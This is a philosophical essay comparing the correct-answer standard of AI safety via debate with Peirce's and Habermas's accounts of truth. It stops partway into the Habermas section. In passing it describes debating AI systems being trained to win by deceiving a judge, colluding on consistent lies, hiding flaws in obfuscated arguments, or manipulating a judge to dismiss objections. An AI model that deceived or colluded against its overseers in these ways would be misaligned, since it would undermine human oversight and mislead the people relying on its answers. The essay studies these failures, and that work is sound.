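# AI debate's definition of a correct answer compared with Peirce, Habermas and the marketplace of ideas

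## How AI debate works and what counts as its correct answer

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot easily answer or check. Two AI systems argue for answers in front of a judge, who is a person or a model standing in for one. The judge picks a winner, and training adjusts each system to make it more likely to win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute have since done much of the theoretical work on it.

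AI debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't judge unaided. A common way to train a system on a vague goal is to have people score its behaviour and to reward whatever they approve of. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by whether a person can demonstrate the right behaviour, only recognise it, or do neither. For example, a person can't demonstrate how to make a simulated robot do a backflip, but can recognise a good attempt. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point the flaw out, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might the reply to that criticism. In a debate, this exchange continues until the person has enough information to decide.

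Training then relies only on the judge's verdict, which leaves open what makes an answer correct. One natural reply is that the correct answer is whatever the judge would accept after unlimited argument. This resembles some older views. Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher writing from the 1870s, tied truth to the opinion on which inquiry would finally settle. Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher and social theorist, for a time tied it to the agreement people would reach in an idealised discussion. According to the "marketplace of ideas", truth tends to win when opinions compete freely. How relevant these views are to AI debate depends on what debate researchers mean by a correct answer, and they do not all mean the same thing.

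### The game

In its simplest form a debate runs as follows.

1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a preset limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which system won.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses (the game is "zero-sum"), and each system learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

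The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, for which Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward includes no separate measure of truth or usefulness, so an agent is rewarded for a falsehood if the judge mistakes it for a useful truth.

Training uses self-play, the technique the program AlphaZero used to learn Go by playing against itself. One model can play both sides, so the two debaters have matched ability, and the model must defend better as it learns to attack better. Because human time is limited, another model can learn to predict people's verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, the debate can stop at step 2, when the user has asked a question and received an answer, with no argument or judge. Beth Barnes, who had run experiments with human debaters, stressed debate's role in training in a 2021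 interview on the podcast AXRP. She said that a single debate gives no particular reason to believe the answer. The hope is that training on many debates produces a model that answers correctly.

AI debate differs from a school debate or a trial in two ways. Each debater can choose the answer it finds easiest to defend, so neither has to argue for a falsehood. A debater can also win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for leaving any argument unanswered. Without this second rule, debates could not be short, because each side would have to answer everything the other had raised.

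### How one line of argument stands for the rest

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so if the exchange ended there Bob would win. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, she resigns and Bali wins. The judge's opinion has moved from Bali to Alaska and back, and the judge may have felt sure at every stage. The debate therefore ends when one debater no longer expects that another statement could change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels able to decide.

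Those four moves leave out many relevant points, such as that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and that Hawaii is both warm and in the United States. All the relevant points and counterpoints form a tree, in which each statement branches into the possible replies to it. A debate follows one path through the tree. Irving and colleagues hold that the reason for the answer is the whole tree, which is far too large to show to anyone, and that the path is evidence about the tree. Alice wanted to win and could have attacked Bali in any way. If another attack would have won, a strong player would have chosen it. Alice chose the passport objection and lost, so the other attacks would probably have lost too.

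*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) follows one of those other paths. The debater for Alaska objects that Bali is far too hot, and the debater for Bali replies that this traveller prefers too hot to too cold. The Alaska debater then says that Alaska is warm in the summer, and the Bali debater replies that it is January. Bali wins again, arguably by a larger margin.

A debater who switches answers should lose. If Alice drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, Bob should win even if Hawaii is the best of the three, because Bob's answer of Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. This would be an odd rule for people, who learn from each other as they talk. Irving and colleagues accept it because they care about the end result of training, and by the end of training a debater that knows about Hawaii should have opened with it.

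All of this depends on how strong the debaters are. Barnes said in her interview that one side's win is evidence for its answer only if the other side was raising the relevant criticisms. If Alice had never thought of the passport, she would still have lost, but her loss would not be evidence about whether the passport ruled Bali out.

One can write the structure down exactly. Let H(q, x, y) equal 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question q after hearing her statement x and Bob's reply y. In a debate of two statements Alice can force a win precisely when

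∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when there is some statement x such that every reply y leaves the judge on her side. Longer debates add further alternations of "there is" and "for every". Irving and colleagues use a standard result from complexity theory to show how far this reaches. If the number of statements may grow as a polynomial in the size of the question, then optimal play (each debater making the moves most likely to win against the best possible replies) can solve every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge needs only a polynomial amount of time.

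Suppose, for example, that Alice claims to know how many primes there are up to 2¹⁰⁰, a range of about 10³⁰ numbers, which is too many for any judge to check. She must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these two counts is also false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about a hundred rounds the dispute concerns a single number. The judge only has to check some sums and test that number for primality. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob cannot win.

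The theorem is weaker support for debate between people's AI assistants than it may seem, and "AI safety via debate" presents it as an analogy. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the designer can choose a judge to suit the problem, but a human judge can't be tailored in this way.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to practice. One AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first system traces through the function, and the dispute narrows to how one library routine behaves, then to which version of the library is used in production. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

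### Lies, refutations and the missing definition of honesty

The case for debate rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. If lying were easier, the same zero-sum reward would train skilled liars. If the claim holds, they hope that at equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy, both will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that self-play can find such equilibria approximately, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as ones trained without safety measures.

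The claim can fail even when the honest debater knows that the opponent is wrong. Later work has focused on obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find, so the honest debater cannot expose it.

Training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. A designer worried about this might want to give both debaters a bonus for honesty, but that would require a test for honesty, and the debate proposal has "no a priori definition of honesty". Without a test, the bonus would go to statements that merely sound consistent, and the debaters could collude in telling consistent lies. Debate therefore relies on each debater to detect the other's lies, since each benefits from exposing them.

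Irving and colleagues lack a definition of truth that a training procedure could apply before the argument, but this does not make them sceptics about truth. Their worry about collusion makes sense only if a statement can be a lie even when nobody in the game disputes it.

### The answer a person would give without limits

Irving and Askell come closer to describing the goal of debate. They write about alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably do what people want, and start from the observation that people often answer questions badly. People have biases and lack expertise, and some problems, such as designing the best transit system, require more computation than a human mind can manage. Sometimes the correct answer also depends on local practice. For example, how much money a player should return in a trust game may differ between communities. Irving and Askell write that in all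 these cases a right answer still exists "as a meaningful concept".

They then ask the reader to imagine a person who has access to all the knowledge in the world, can think for as long as it takes, and has someone to point out their biases in a way that helps them avoid them. They suggest that one could define alignment as "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed". They call this reflective equilibrium, the philosophers' term for the state in which a person's judgments and principles agree after full reflection. Debate is an attempt to approximate it.

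Irving and Askell consider it unclear whether reflective equilibrium is a well-defined concept for humans at all. They quote the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a person is a perfectly rational being inside an error-prone psychological shell. If he is right, removing a person's errors may not reveal a settled set of views, and what the person ends up saying may depend on which limitations are removed. Irving and Askell also expect some disagreements between individuals and between cultures to remain however much people reflect. On their account, an aligned system would recognise such a disagreement and either find an action that is reasonable on all sides or leave the matter for people to deliberate on further.

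The definition is limited to alignment with human values, and Irving and Askell discuss only one person throughout because the problem is hard enough for one. They leave open whether some actions are good in an objective sense that most people do not recognise, since nobody can yet train a system on that sense of "good". They include plain facts among the things a system has to learn from human answers, for example that rain falls from clouds. But having to learn a fact from human answers does not imply that it is true because an unhurried and unbiased person would say so.

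Other writers on debate have used similar language. Barnes described one model of a good answer as the answer a human would give with more thought and more resources. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) discusses training a language model to draft laws and contracts, where every passage of a very long document has to be correct and "correctness is defined by human judgement". The paper informally summarises its theorems as showing that if extremely extensive human reflection could verify the solution to a problem, then competing debaters plus a constant amount of human judgement can verify it too. Extensive reflection sets the standard, and debate is a way of meeting it with far less human judgement. That standard seems about right for a contract, because what a clause requires depends on how people (in the worst case a court) would interpret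 it, but it is much less obviously right for a question in physics.

### Short debates, perfect play and unlimited argument

"The verdict" can mean at least three things in AI debate. In the ordinary sense, it is the judge's decision at the end of an actual, short debate between two AI systems, however skilled training has made them. That verdict can be wrong because a debater overlooked something or the judge was tired.

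The theorems concern the outcome of optimal play at a fixed length. Even perfect players can make only a limited number of statements, and Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, measure the effect of this limit in a simple model. A world is a long list of features, and a question is about some function of those features. Each statement reveals one feature to a judge, who updates correctly on what the debaters reveal. If the question depends on no more features than each debater has statements, optimal play yields the true answer, because either debater can reveal everything relevant alone. If it depends on even one more feature, the error can be as large as the answer scale allows.

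Suppose the question is whether ten conditions all hold. Each had an independent even chance of holding, and in fact they all do. With five statements, an honest debater who makes no mistakes can establish only five of the conditions, while the other debater uses up its turns on irrelevant features. The judge then assigns a probability of 1 in 32 to the true answer. With nine statements from the same honest debater, the probability is one half, and with ten it is 1.

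The third candidate is the limit verdict, which is the verdict the judge would eventually reach and never change if the argument continued forever. In the case of the ten conditions, it exists and is true, but only because the relevant features run out and the judge reasons flawlessly. People may keep changing their minds, in which case there is no limit verdict. Irving and colleagues list a lack of convergence among their reasons to worry, and say that the method is not working if each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end of a debate.

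No one proposes to run an unlimited debate. The 2018 design needs a reasonably low number of statements, and even the polynomial length in the theorem is a limit. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem an efficient debate can decide, the number of transcript bits the judge must inspect grows only logarithmically with the problem's size. "Unlimited argument" is an idealisation added to debate to describe what the short version approximates.

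*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument a developer might make that a debate-trained system is safe. The argument explicitly uses a hypothetical computation, called M, as the standard for debate's answers. M produces every possible argument and counterargument at every stage, and simulated human judges rule on every path through the resulting tree. Running M would take far too much computation, and debate is supposed to reach the same results with much less. Debate may fail to do this when an argument is obfuscated, because the argument can contain a flaw that expanding the whole tree would expose but that two real debaters cannot find.

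Even when the argument is exhaustive, M is still not quite a judge who has heard all of it, because each ruling in M covers only one path. Buhl and colleagues point out that a debater could define a term one way in one subclaim and another way in the next, and that judges who see only the ends of the branches might not catch it.

### Three readings of "correct"

Irving and colleagues use an unrevealed coin flip as an example of what debate cannot handle. Suppose both debaters see the coin land heads, but the judge never sees it. One debater says heads and the other says tails. The judge has nothing to check, and each debater can match whatever the other claims to have seen.

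On the *acceptance definition*, the correct answer is the one the judge would accept after unlimited argument. Unlimited argument about the coin gives the judge no reason to prefer heads. So either there is no correct answer, or the judge's arbitrary leaning creates one. A defender can reply that a judge with all the knowledge in the world, like the person in Irving and Askell's thought experiment, would know how the coin fell. That reply handles the case, but only by relying on the judge's knowledge where the definition was supposed to rely on argument.

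On the *test reading*, which is the everyday one, "heads" is correct because the coin landed heads. The judge's verdict is only evidence of that, and in this case it is worthless evidence. Kovařík and Carey use the test reading in their mathematical model, which includes a function that measures how far each answer deviates from the truth about the world. That function does not include the judge's verdict. Buhl and colleagues rely on the test reading too. They argue separately that the trained system's outputs match those of M, apart from small perturbations, and that M's outputs are mostly true. If "true" just meant "what M outputs", the second claim would need no defence. They think it needs a substantial one, because judges may share a bias and because some truths may be knowable only through long experience that nobody can turn into a step-by-step argument. Their sketch also leaves out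 questions that involve value judgements, where it is hardest to point to an independent fact of the matter.

Experimenters almost have to adopt the test reading, because they need an answer key. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, studies whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal of correctness, but only in domains where the answers can be verified. Irving and Askell recognized this problem early on. They want to use debate on problems with "no other source of truth", but nobody can measure whether debate worked on those problems.

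A third option, the *stand-in reading*, is to treat the verdict as a usable training target and make no claim about what truth is. The designer would drop the coin from the training questions simply because the reward for it would be noise. Barnes sounded close to this when she said that the assurances people could expect from debate would mostly look like "we can't do any better" rather than a positive reason for trust. This reading is appealingly modest, but it gives no way to tell whether the target is mistaken. Somebody who suspects that training has rewarded an error has to take a standard of error from one of the other two readings.

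Theoretical papers can combine the readings without saying so. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) count a protocol as successful if every equilibrium of the game leads the answering system to be correct on almost all questions. Debates can fail this standard, as on the test reading. However, the correct answer is defined by a computation that uses human judgement as an "oracle", a black box whose replies are taken as given in the proof. In this framework, a debate can therefore miss the correct answer, but the human replies that determine that answer cannot be wrong.

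Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for protocols that would tolerate some systematic error by human judges. In a comment under the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify the assumed error rate by experiment, given that many of the questions have no source of ground truth. The objection is fair, but only someone who holds the test reading has to answer it. On the acceptance definition, a judge can err in the short run, but the limit verdict can't be wrong because there is no further fact it has to match.

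### Definition and criterion

Philosophers distinguish a definition of truth, which states what it means for an answer to be correct, from a criterion of truth, which people can use to recognise correct answers. Similarly, litmus paper is a good criterion of acidity because it turns red in acid, but chemists define acids differently, for instance as substances that give up protons. A batch of litmus paper can therefore be faulty, which would be impossible if "acid" meant "whatever turns this paper red".

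Under the acceptance definition, the correct answer is the one the judge would accept after unlimited argument, whereas under the test reading such acceptance is at most a very good criterion of correctness. A judge accepting the wrong answer even after unlimited argument is therefore a contradiction under the acceptance definition, but under the test reading it is a possible failure that a developer would badly want to know about. Even if verdicts after unlimited argument always matched the facts, this would not settle which view is right, because acceptance could be a perfectly reliable criterion of correctness without being its definition.

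On either view, an actual short debate is only a criterion. People who hold the acceptance definition use it as evidence of what the limit verdict would be, while people who hold the test reading use it as evidence of how things are. Both therefore need the central claim about lying and refuting, or a similar one, to explain why Alice's defeat over a passport is evidence about arguments that nobody made. They disagree only about whether someone who knew the limit verdict could still be wrong about the answer.

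## Peirce: truth as what inquiry would settle on

Peirce was a scientist and logician as well as a philosopher, and his account of truth starts from how scientists settle questions. He set it out in two papers, in 1877 and 1878, and was still revising it thirty years later. Its best-known sentence closely resembles the acceptance definition, but Peirce was describing inquiry, which includes experiments and has no judge. He also had a low opinion of methods that rely on discussion alone.

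### The pragmatic maxim and the "fated" opinion

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce distinguishes three grades of clarity. A person reaches the first by being able to pick out examples of a concept, the second by being able to define it, and the third by knowing what to expect if it applies to something. Peirce's rule for reaching the third grade, which philosophers call the pragmatic maxim, is that our whole idea of a thing is our idea of the effects we take it to have, counting only effects that could conceivably matter in practice. To call something hard is to expect that many other substances will not scratch it. Peirce also used the maxim to dismiss disputes. If Catholics and Protestants agree about every effect that communion wine has on the senses, now and later, he thought it foolish of them to suppose that they disagree about what it is.

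Peirce then applied the maxim to reality. He accepted the verbal definition of the real as whatever has its properties regardless of what anybody thinks they are, but he thought it left the idea unclear because nobody could learn from it what to expect. He argued that the only effect of real things is to cause beliefs, so he asked how a true belief differs from a false one.

Peirce based his definition of truth on scientific practice. One investigator measures the speed of light from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others by the methods of Fizeau and Foucault or by comparing electrical measurements. Their results may differ at first, but they converge as each investigator improves his method. Peirce thought all research worked like this. He concluded that what people mean by the truth is "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all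 who ...", and that the real is whatever that opinion represents. In a footnote, he explains that by fate he means only what is sure to happen, as in the saying that everybody is fated to die.

Peirce saw that this seems to contradict his definition of reality, because if the real is what the final opinion represents, it depends on what people think. He replied that it does not depend on what "you or I or any finite number of men" think, and that nobody chooses what the final opinion will be. Human perversity could delay agreement indefinitely, or even lead everyone to accept an arbitrary claim for as long as humanity lasts, but the claim would still not be true. If another species later took up the investigation, it would arrive at the opinion that humans had missed.

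### From "will" to "would"

The word "fated" still sounds like a prediction about scientists, which could fail for irrelevant reasons, such as a war that kills them all. Peirce had already put it more carefully in 1877, when he asked for a method by which everyone's conclusion would be the same "if inquiry were sufficiently persisted in". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) traces how he came to rely on the conditional. In 1901 he described truth as a statement's agreement with "the ideal limit towards which endless investigation would tend to bring scientific belief". In 1908 he added that truth can consist only in the satisfaction inquirers would reach if they pushed inquiry to its end, not in any they actually reach.

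Peirce also became less sure that inquiry has an end to reach. Legg (2014), in *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth*, quotes a 1908 letter in which he declines to say it is certain that there is any belief a person would come to by inquiring far enough. He says only that such a belief, and nothing else, is what he calls truth. The philosopher Christopher Hookway describes this as a move from fate to a "regulative hope", a hope that people need in order to make sense of inquiring at all, whether or not they have evidence for it. In one version of the 1878 paper, the followers of science are "fully persuaded" that investigation will settle every question it applies to, and in another they have a "cheerful hope" that it will.

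The later, conditional formula works only if tests that nobody carries out have definite outcomes. In the 1878 paper, Peirce denied that they do. He imagined a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and stays there until it burns up. Calling that diamond soft would not be false, he argued, only an awkward way to talk, because what would have happened in circumstances that never arose is not a question of fact. If he was right, there is also no fact about what inquiry would have concluded on a question that nobody investigated.

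The acceptance definition needs the same assumption, because it makes the correct answer depend on what a judge would have said in circumstances that never arise. The diamond's crystal structure explains why it would have resisted a scratch. It is less clear what in a judge's mind could determine a verdict on arguments the judge has never heard.

### Four ways to settle a belief

Peirce did not count every lasting agreement as truth. *The Fixation of Belief* (1877) starts from doubt, which he describes as an irritation that people struggle to escape. Belief ends the irritation and leaves a habit that guides action. He calls the struggle "inquiry" and concludes that its only aim is to settle opinion. People are satisfied once they firmly believe something, whether or not it is true, though they may say that they want true opinions. He then compares four methods of settling belief.

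The method of tenacity is to pick an answer and avoid everything that might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper, in case its fallacies changed his mind about free trade. Peirce thinks the method fails in practice, though he doesn't call it irrational. He thinks people can't help noticing that others disagree with them, and that those other opinions may be just as good.

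Under the method of authority, the state fixes everybody's opinions through teaching, censorship and, if necessary, massacre. This has worked for centuries at a time. But no institution can control opinion on every subject. Some people will always notice that people in other countries and other ages have believed different things, and that they hold their own beliefs only by accident of upbringing.

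The a priori method lets people think and talk freely until they arrive at beliefs that seem "agreeable to reason". Peirce's main example is metaphysics. Plato found it reasonable that the distances between the heavenly spheres should match the lengths of strings that make harmonious chords, while Kepler at first preferred a scheme based on the regular solids. Peirce considers this method far more respectable than tenacity or authority, yet he says its failure has been the most obvious. It makes inquiry resemble the development of taste, which follows fashion, and he thought this was why philosophers had swung between materialism and its opposite since the earliest times.

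Peirce thought these three methods lack an "external permanency", a cause of belief on which human thinking has no effect. The method of science assumes that real things have properties independent of anyone's opinion and that they affect people's senses according to regular laws. Two investigators may start from opposite opinions, but the same object acts on both, so with enough experience and reasoning they should reach the same conclusion. Peirce admitted that science can't prove this assumption, because the method relies on it. He claimed only that practising science gives no reason to doubt the assumption, whereas each of the other methods leads people to doubt it.

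Peirce also claimed that science is the only one of the four methods of settling belief that a person can follow badly. A state that relies on authority can't apply its method wrongly, since the only test of how it suppresses heresy is what the state thinks. A metaphysician who aims to think as he is inclined to think will certainly succeed. But a scientist may follow rules that further investigation would show to be wrong.

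Misak (1991), in *Truth and the end of inquiry*, defends Peirce's account of truth but doubts that the other methods must fail. Kappner, in *Why Should We Adopt the Scientific Method?*, quotes her example of a community led by a guru or an astrologer, which can dismiss every dissenter as incompetent. If the community is homogeneous enough, its beliefs may never come under pressure, and if truth is whatever belief is permanently settled, those beliefs would be true. Misak responds by narrowing what counts as a belief. Brainwashing may fix some mental state, but a genuine belief has to be sensitive to evidence. Kappner objects that this isn't what Peirce or anyone else means by belief. Peirce's own example of belief was the Assassins, who rushed to their deaths on command because they believed that obedience would earn them everlasting happiness. Kappner prefers the empirical reply that closed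 societies do change in the long run, because they have to adapt.

The limit verdict has the same weakness. A skilled debater might persuade a judge to treat every further objection as a liar's trick, and the verdict would then never change. Following Misak, one could count only the verdicts of judges who remain open to evidence. That restriction seems sensible, but acceptance after unlimited argument would then not be enough to make an answer correct, and someone would also have to decide which judges qualify.

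### Misak's elucidation

Misak's version of Peirce's view is that truth is what people would agree on if they pursued inquiry "as far as it could fruitfully go". This doesn't require inquiry to have a final date, because inquiry into a question has gone far enough when nothing more would improve the resulting belief. Misak argues elsewhere that there would then be no point in refusing to call the belief true.

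She denies that this is a definition. On her reading, Peirce set out to describe the consequences of a statement's being true. His account offers, as Kappner quotes her, "a specification of the chief symptoms or expectations of truth". The main expectation is that if a hypothesis is true, experience would not in the end overturn it if people inquired into it diligently. Similarly, doctors can know what to expect of a patient with measles without defining measles.

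An elucidation of this kind tells people what they commit themselves to when they call something true. It isn't much use as a criterion, because nobody can observe that a belief will survive all future inquiry. But it is easier to defend than a definition, which has to hold without exception in both directions and so is open to counterexamples such as buried secrets (facts whose evidence is lost).

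Peirce's writings give mixed support to the view that agreement is all there is to truth. He wrote that the fated opinion is what "we mean by the truth", and his maxim makes the expected effects the whole of a concept, which seems to leave nothing for a definition to add. But he never rejected the ordinary idea that a true belief corresponds to reality, which he considered correct as a verbal definition but useless. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of a book on Peirce, quotes a manuscript in which he describes a true proposition as "a representation of the real as it really is". This description is hard to reconcile with the view that truth is only agreement. Kappner describes Misak's book as a reconstruction of Peirce's account, not a strict interpretation of the texts.

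If Misak is right, Peirce gives the acceptance definition less support than his famous sentence suggests. Her version fits the test reading, since the facts make an answer correct and a correct answer can be expected to survive inquiry. It also implies that anyone who says a debate-trained system answers correctly is predicting that its answers will hold up. Developers could test that prediction by reopening old questions when new evidence arrives and counting how many answers no longer hold up.

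### Legg's defence of the limit

Peirce's account relies on a limit that nobody reaches. Legg defends this with a comparison that Peirce himself used. A computer can calculate π to more and more decimal places without ever finishing, yet π is a definite number. Legg takes the "end" of inquiry to mean its aim, not the moment it stops. Bertrand Russell joked that the last man on earth would be too busy keeping warm to have wiser opinions than ours. That is a problem only if truth is whatever the last survivor believes.

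Richard Rorty, a later pragmatist, objected that an ideal audience whose approval guarantees truth is as impossible as a largest integer. Legg replies that in calculus an infinite sum can have a definite, finite value. This shows that an endless process can determine an answer, but not that inquiry is such a process. The sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … is also endless but never settles on a value, much like a judge who keeps switching between Alaska and Bali. Inquiry also differs from calculating π. In the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + …, which converges to π, the error at every stage is smaller than the next term, so one always knows how close one is. Legg accepts that inquiry has no such bound, and notes that on Peirce's view people have probably reached the truth on many matters but can never be sure which.

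Mark Johnston raised a more technical objection. If the end of inquiry is an ideal theory from which every truth follows, then Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules it out, because any such theory that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Legg questions whether Peirce needs every truth to be provable in the final opinion, and adds that he need not believe in one final theory at all. Let A(q, t) mean that inquiry has answered question q by time t. Peirce hopes that

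∀q ∃t A(q, t),

that is, that each question gets its answer at some time or other. It doesn't follow that

∃t ∀q A(q, t),

which would require a time when every question has its answer, just as the fact that everyone has a loving father doesn't imply that one man is the loving father of everyone. The acceptance definition can make use of this reply. Irving and Askell imagine a person with all the knowledge in the world, but the definition only needs a judge who would eventually settle the question at hand.

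Quine objects that "nearer" makes sense for numbers but not for theories. Legg answers that scientists often compare theories by their new predictions. The theory that the Earth goes round the Sun at first made some false predictions, for example that Venus should visibly change size during the year. It won support anyway because the new predictions it got right were so striking. Galileo and Kepler later removed the false ones.

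### One judge and two rivals

Any lesson for AI debate has to be inferred from what Peirce, Misak and Legg say about inquiry, since they were not writing about debate. One difference between debate and inquiry as Peirce describes it is that a debate has a single judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatism* (2008) discusses an 1868 paper in which Peirce criticised Descartes for making the individual mind the test of certainty. "To make single individuals absolute judges of truth is most pernicious," he wrote. In the successful sciences, he said, a theory stays on probation until the people who study the matter agree.

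One judge's settled opinion may reflect that judge's quirks. A developer could average out these quirks by using many judges, or a model that predicts what many people would say, but the errors that the judges share would remain. Unlike a fixed set of judges, Peirce's community is always open to newcomers who might discover a shared error, including any species that investigates after humans are gone. This difference matters less when the question concerns what one person values. For a debate about where somebody should go on holiday, a single judge may be appropriate.

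The debaters are also rivals, and Peirce had a low opinion of disputation. He describes medieval teachers who each took an unoccupied philosophical position, dug in, and came out from time to time to fight the others. He preferred Socrates, who would have been delighted to lose an argument because he would have learned something. In AI debate, a debater that learns something halfway through and changes its answer loses. But debaters do change between debates, since a system that keeps losing when it proposes Alaska becomes less likely to propose it. If anything in the method corresponds to Peirce's inquiry, it is probably the whole course of training rather than any single debate.

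Peirce does not require inquirers to be friendly, either. He says investigators with "the most antagonistic views" converge because a force outside them carries them to the same conclusion. For AI debaters, that force is the judge's verdict, so they will converge on whatever the judge rewards. This leads to the truth only if something outside the judge also corrects the judge.

Rivalry between debaters suits Peirce's account fairly well in one respect. He held that discussion is idle without "a real and living doubt", and training rewards a debater for raising doubts that the judge would not have thought of. A verdict that survives a strong opponent has passed a harder test than one that nobody had reason to challenge.

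The two methods also favour different kinds of argument. Peirce wanted philosophy to copy the sciences and rely on the number and variety of its arguments. He compared this kind of reasoning to a cable, which can hold even if each fibre is slender, whereas a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. AI debate seems better suited to chains, because a debater can win by exposing one flaw. If a case rests on forty weak pieces of evidence, the opponent has forty targets. An opponent of Copernicus, for example, could have won just by mentioning Venus. The honest debater could claim instead that most of the forty hold up and that together they make the conclusion likely. But the judge would then have to weigh all the evidence together, and debate follows a single line of argument to spare the judge that work.

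### Debate without experiments

A follower of Peirce could go further and say that AI debate is just the a priori method with more skilled speakers. Peirce describes that method as "men conversing together and regarding matters in different lights", which also fits a debate. The judge ends up believing what seems reasonable, and training makes the debaters expert in what this sort of judge finds reasonable. Judges from another century might settle on something else, and Peirce thought that discovering such differences should make people doubt their beliefs. Under the acceptance definition, the limit verdict also can't be wrong, just as a state that relies on authority can't be wrong about how to suppress heresy.

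Peirce considered a standard close to the limit verdict in the opening pages of the 1878 paper. He guesses that Descartes called an idea "distinct" if discussion could never reveal anything unclear in it. He treats this standard as a relic of an outdated philosophy. He also criticises Leibniz, who developed it, for failing to see that the mind, like a machine that needs power, can transform knowledge but can't originate any "unless it be fed with facts of observation".

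In an example that Legg quotes, Peirce imagines that he has persuaded himself, and everyone else who has seen the inkstand on his table, that it is an optical illusion. A debater with a false answer hopes to mislead a judge in much the same way. Peirce relied instead on the camera, the balance and new witnesses, which he expected would eventually force people to recognise the inkstand. A photograph or a reading from a balance is not itself an argument, although somebody may have to argue about what it shows.

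The charge is too strong, however, because AI debaters can do more than talk. Irving and colleagues let them reveal parts of a question too big for the judge to take in. In one example, the question is whether a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky supports cosmic inflation (the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast). A debater can show the judge a small region of the picture, and the method works only if what the debater reveals "cannot be a lie". The pixels are the same whoever looks at them, so they are an external permanency, though a small one. The dispute over a computer program is similar, since it ends when a person looks up which version of a library is in use.

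Peirce also had a broad notion of experience, which Kappner explains as covering anything that forces itself on people whether they like it or not, including what they find when working with mathematical diagrams. When the debate about primes narrows to a single number and the judge tests it, the result doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. The charge therefore mostly fails in mathematics and programming.

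It has more force for questions about nature. Debaters can cite other people's experiments, but a judge who can't check the reports has to take somebody's word for them. Scientists trust each other's reports too, but they can repeat an experiment if they become suspicious. Debaters might also request new observations. Irving and colleagues mention a version of debate for systems that act in the world, such as robots, with a separate debate about each action. Experiments could be handled the same way. The debaters would argue about which experiment to do, somebody would do it, and the next debate would start from the result. Peirce would presumably have accepted this as a form of science. But the definition of a correct answer would then have to change to what the judge would accept after unlimited observation as well as unlimited argument.

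This addition makes it harder for a short debate to stand in for the ideal. The philosopher Auguste Comte gave the chemical composition of the stars as an example of something nobody could ever discover. Peirce liked to point out that the spectroscope, which made it possible to discover this, appeared almost immediately afterwards. Before then, two perfect debaters could have argued for ever about what the stars contain without giving a judge good reason to prefer either answer. Alice's defeat over the passport counts as evidence because a strong debater could have found any better objection by thinking. But no debater can find the result of an experiment just by thinking, so a debater's failure to mention a result that nobody has yet obtained is not evidence about how the experiment would turn out.

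## Habermas: truth as agreement under ideal conditions of discussion

Peirce relied on a world outside human thinking to correct what people believe. In 1973 Habermas instead explained truth as the agreement people could reach by discussing a question under ideal conditions. He held that people settle whether something is the case by argument, not by the bare evidence of experience. His theory sounds closer to AI debate than Peirce's, with its telescopes and balances, but Habermas expected participants to seek an understanding with each other, whereas training rewards AI debaters for winning. In the 1990s he also gave up the theory for factual questions, though he kept a version of it for moral ones.

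### Truth as a claim that a speaker can defend

Habermas set out the theory in the essay "Wahrheitstheorien" ("Theories of Truth"), which starts from what people do when they assert something. Ueda (2020), in *Kantian Pragmatism and the Habermasian Anti-Deflationist Account of Truth*, gives the example of someone who says "Susan is clever". The speaker also claims that this is true, that it is right to say it, and that they mean it. Habermas calls these validity claims, and listeners usually accept them without comment. If a listener challenges the claim to truth, the speaker and listener move from ordinary talk to what Habermas calls discourse, where they treat Susan's cleverness as a hypothesis to be judged only by reasons.

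Habermas thought that the word "true" was useful in arguments, where speakers use it to mark claims they undertake to defend. In ordinary talk, "It is true that Susan is clever" adds almost nothing to "Susan is clever". Lafont (1995), in *Truth, Knowledge and Reality*, quotes his conclusion that "the truth condition of statements is the potential agreement of everyone else".

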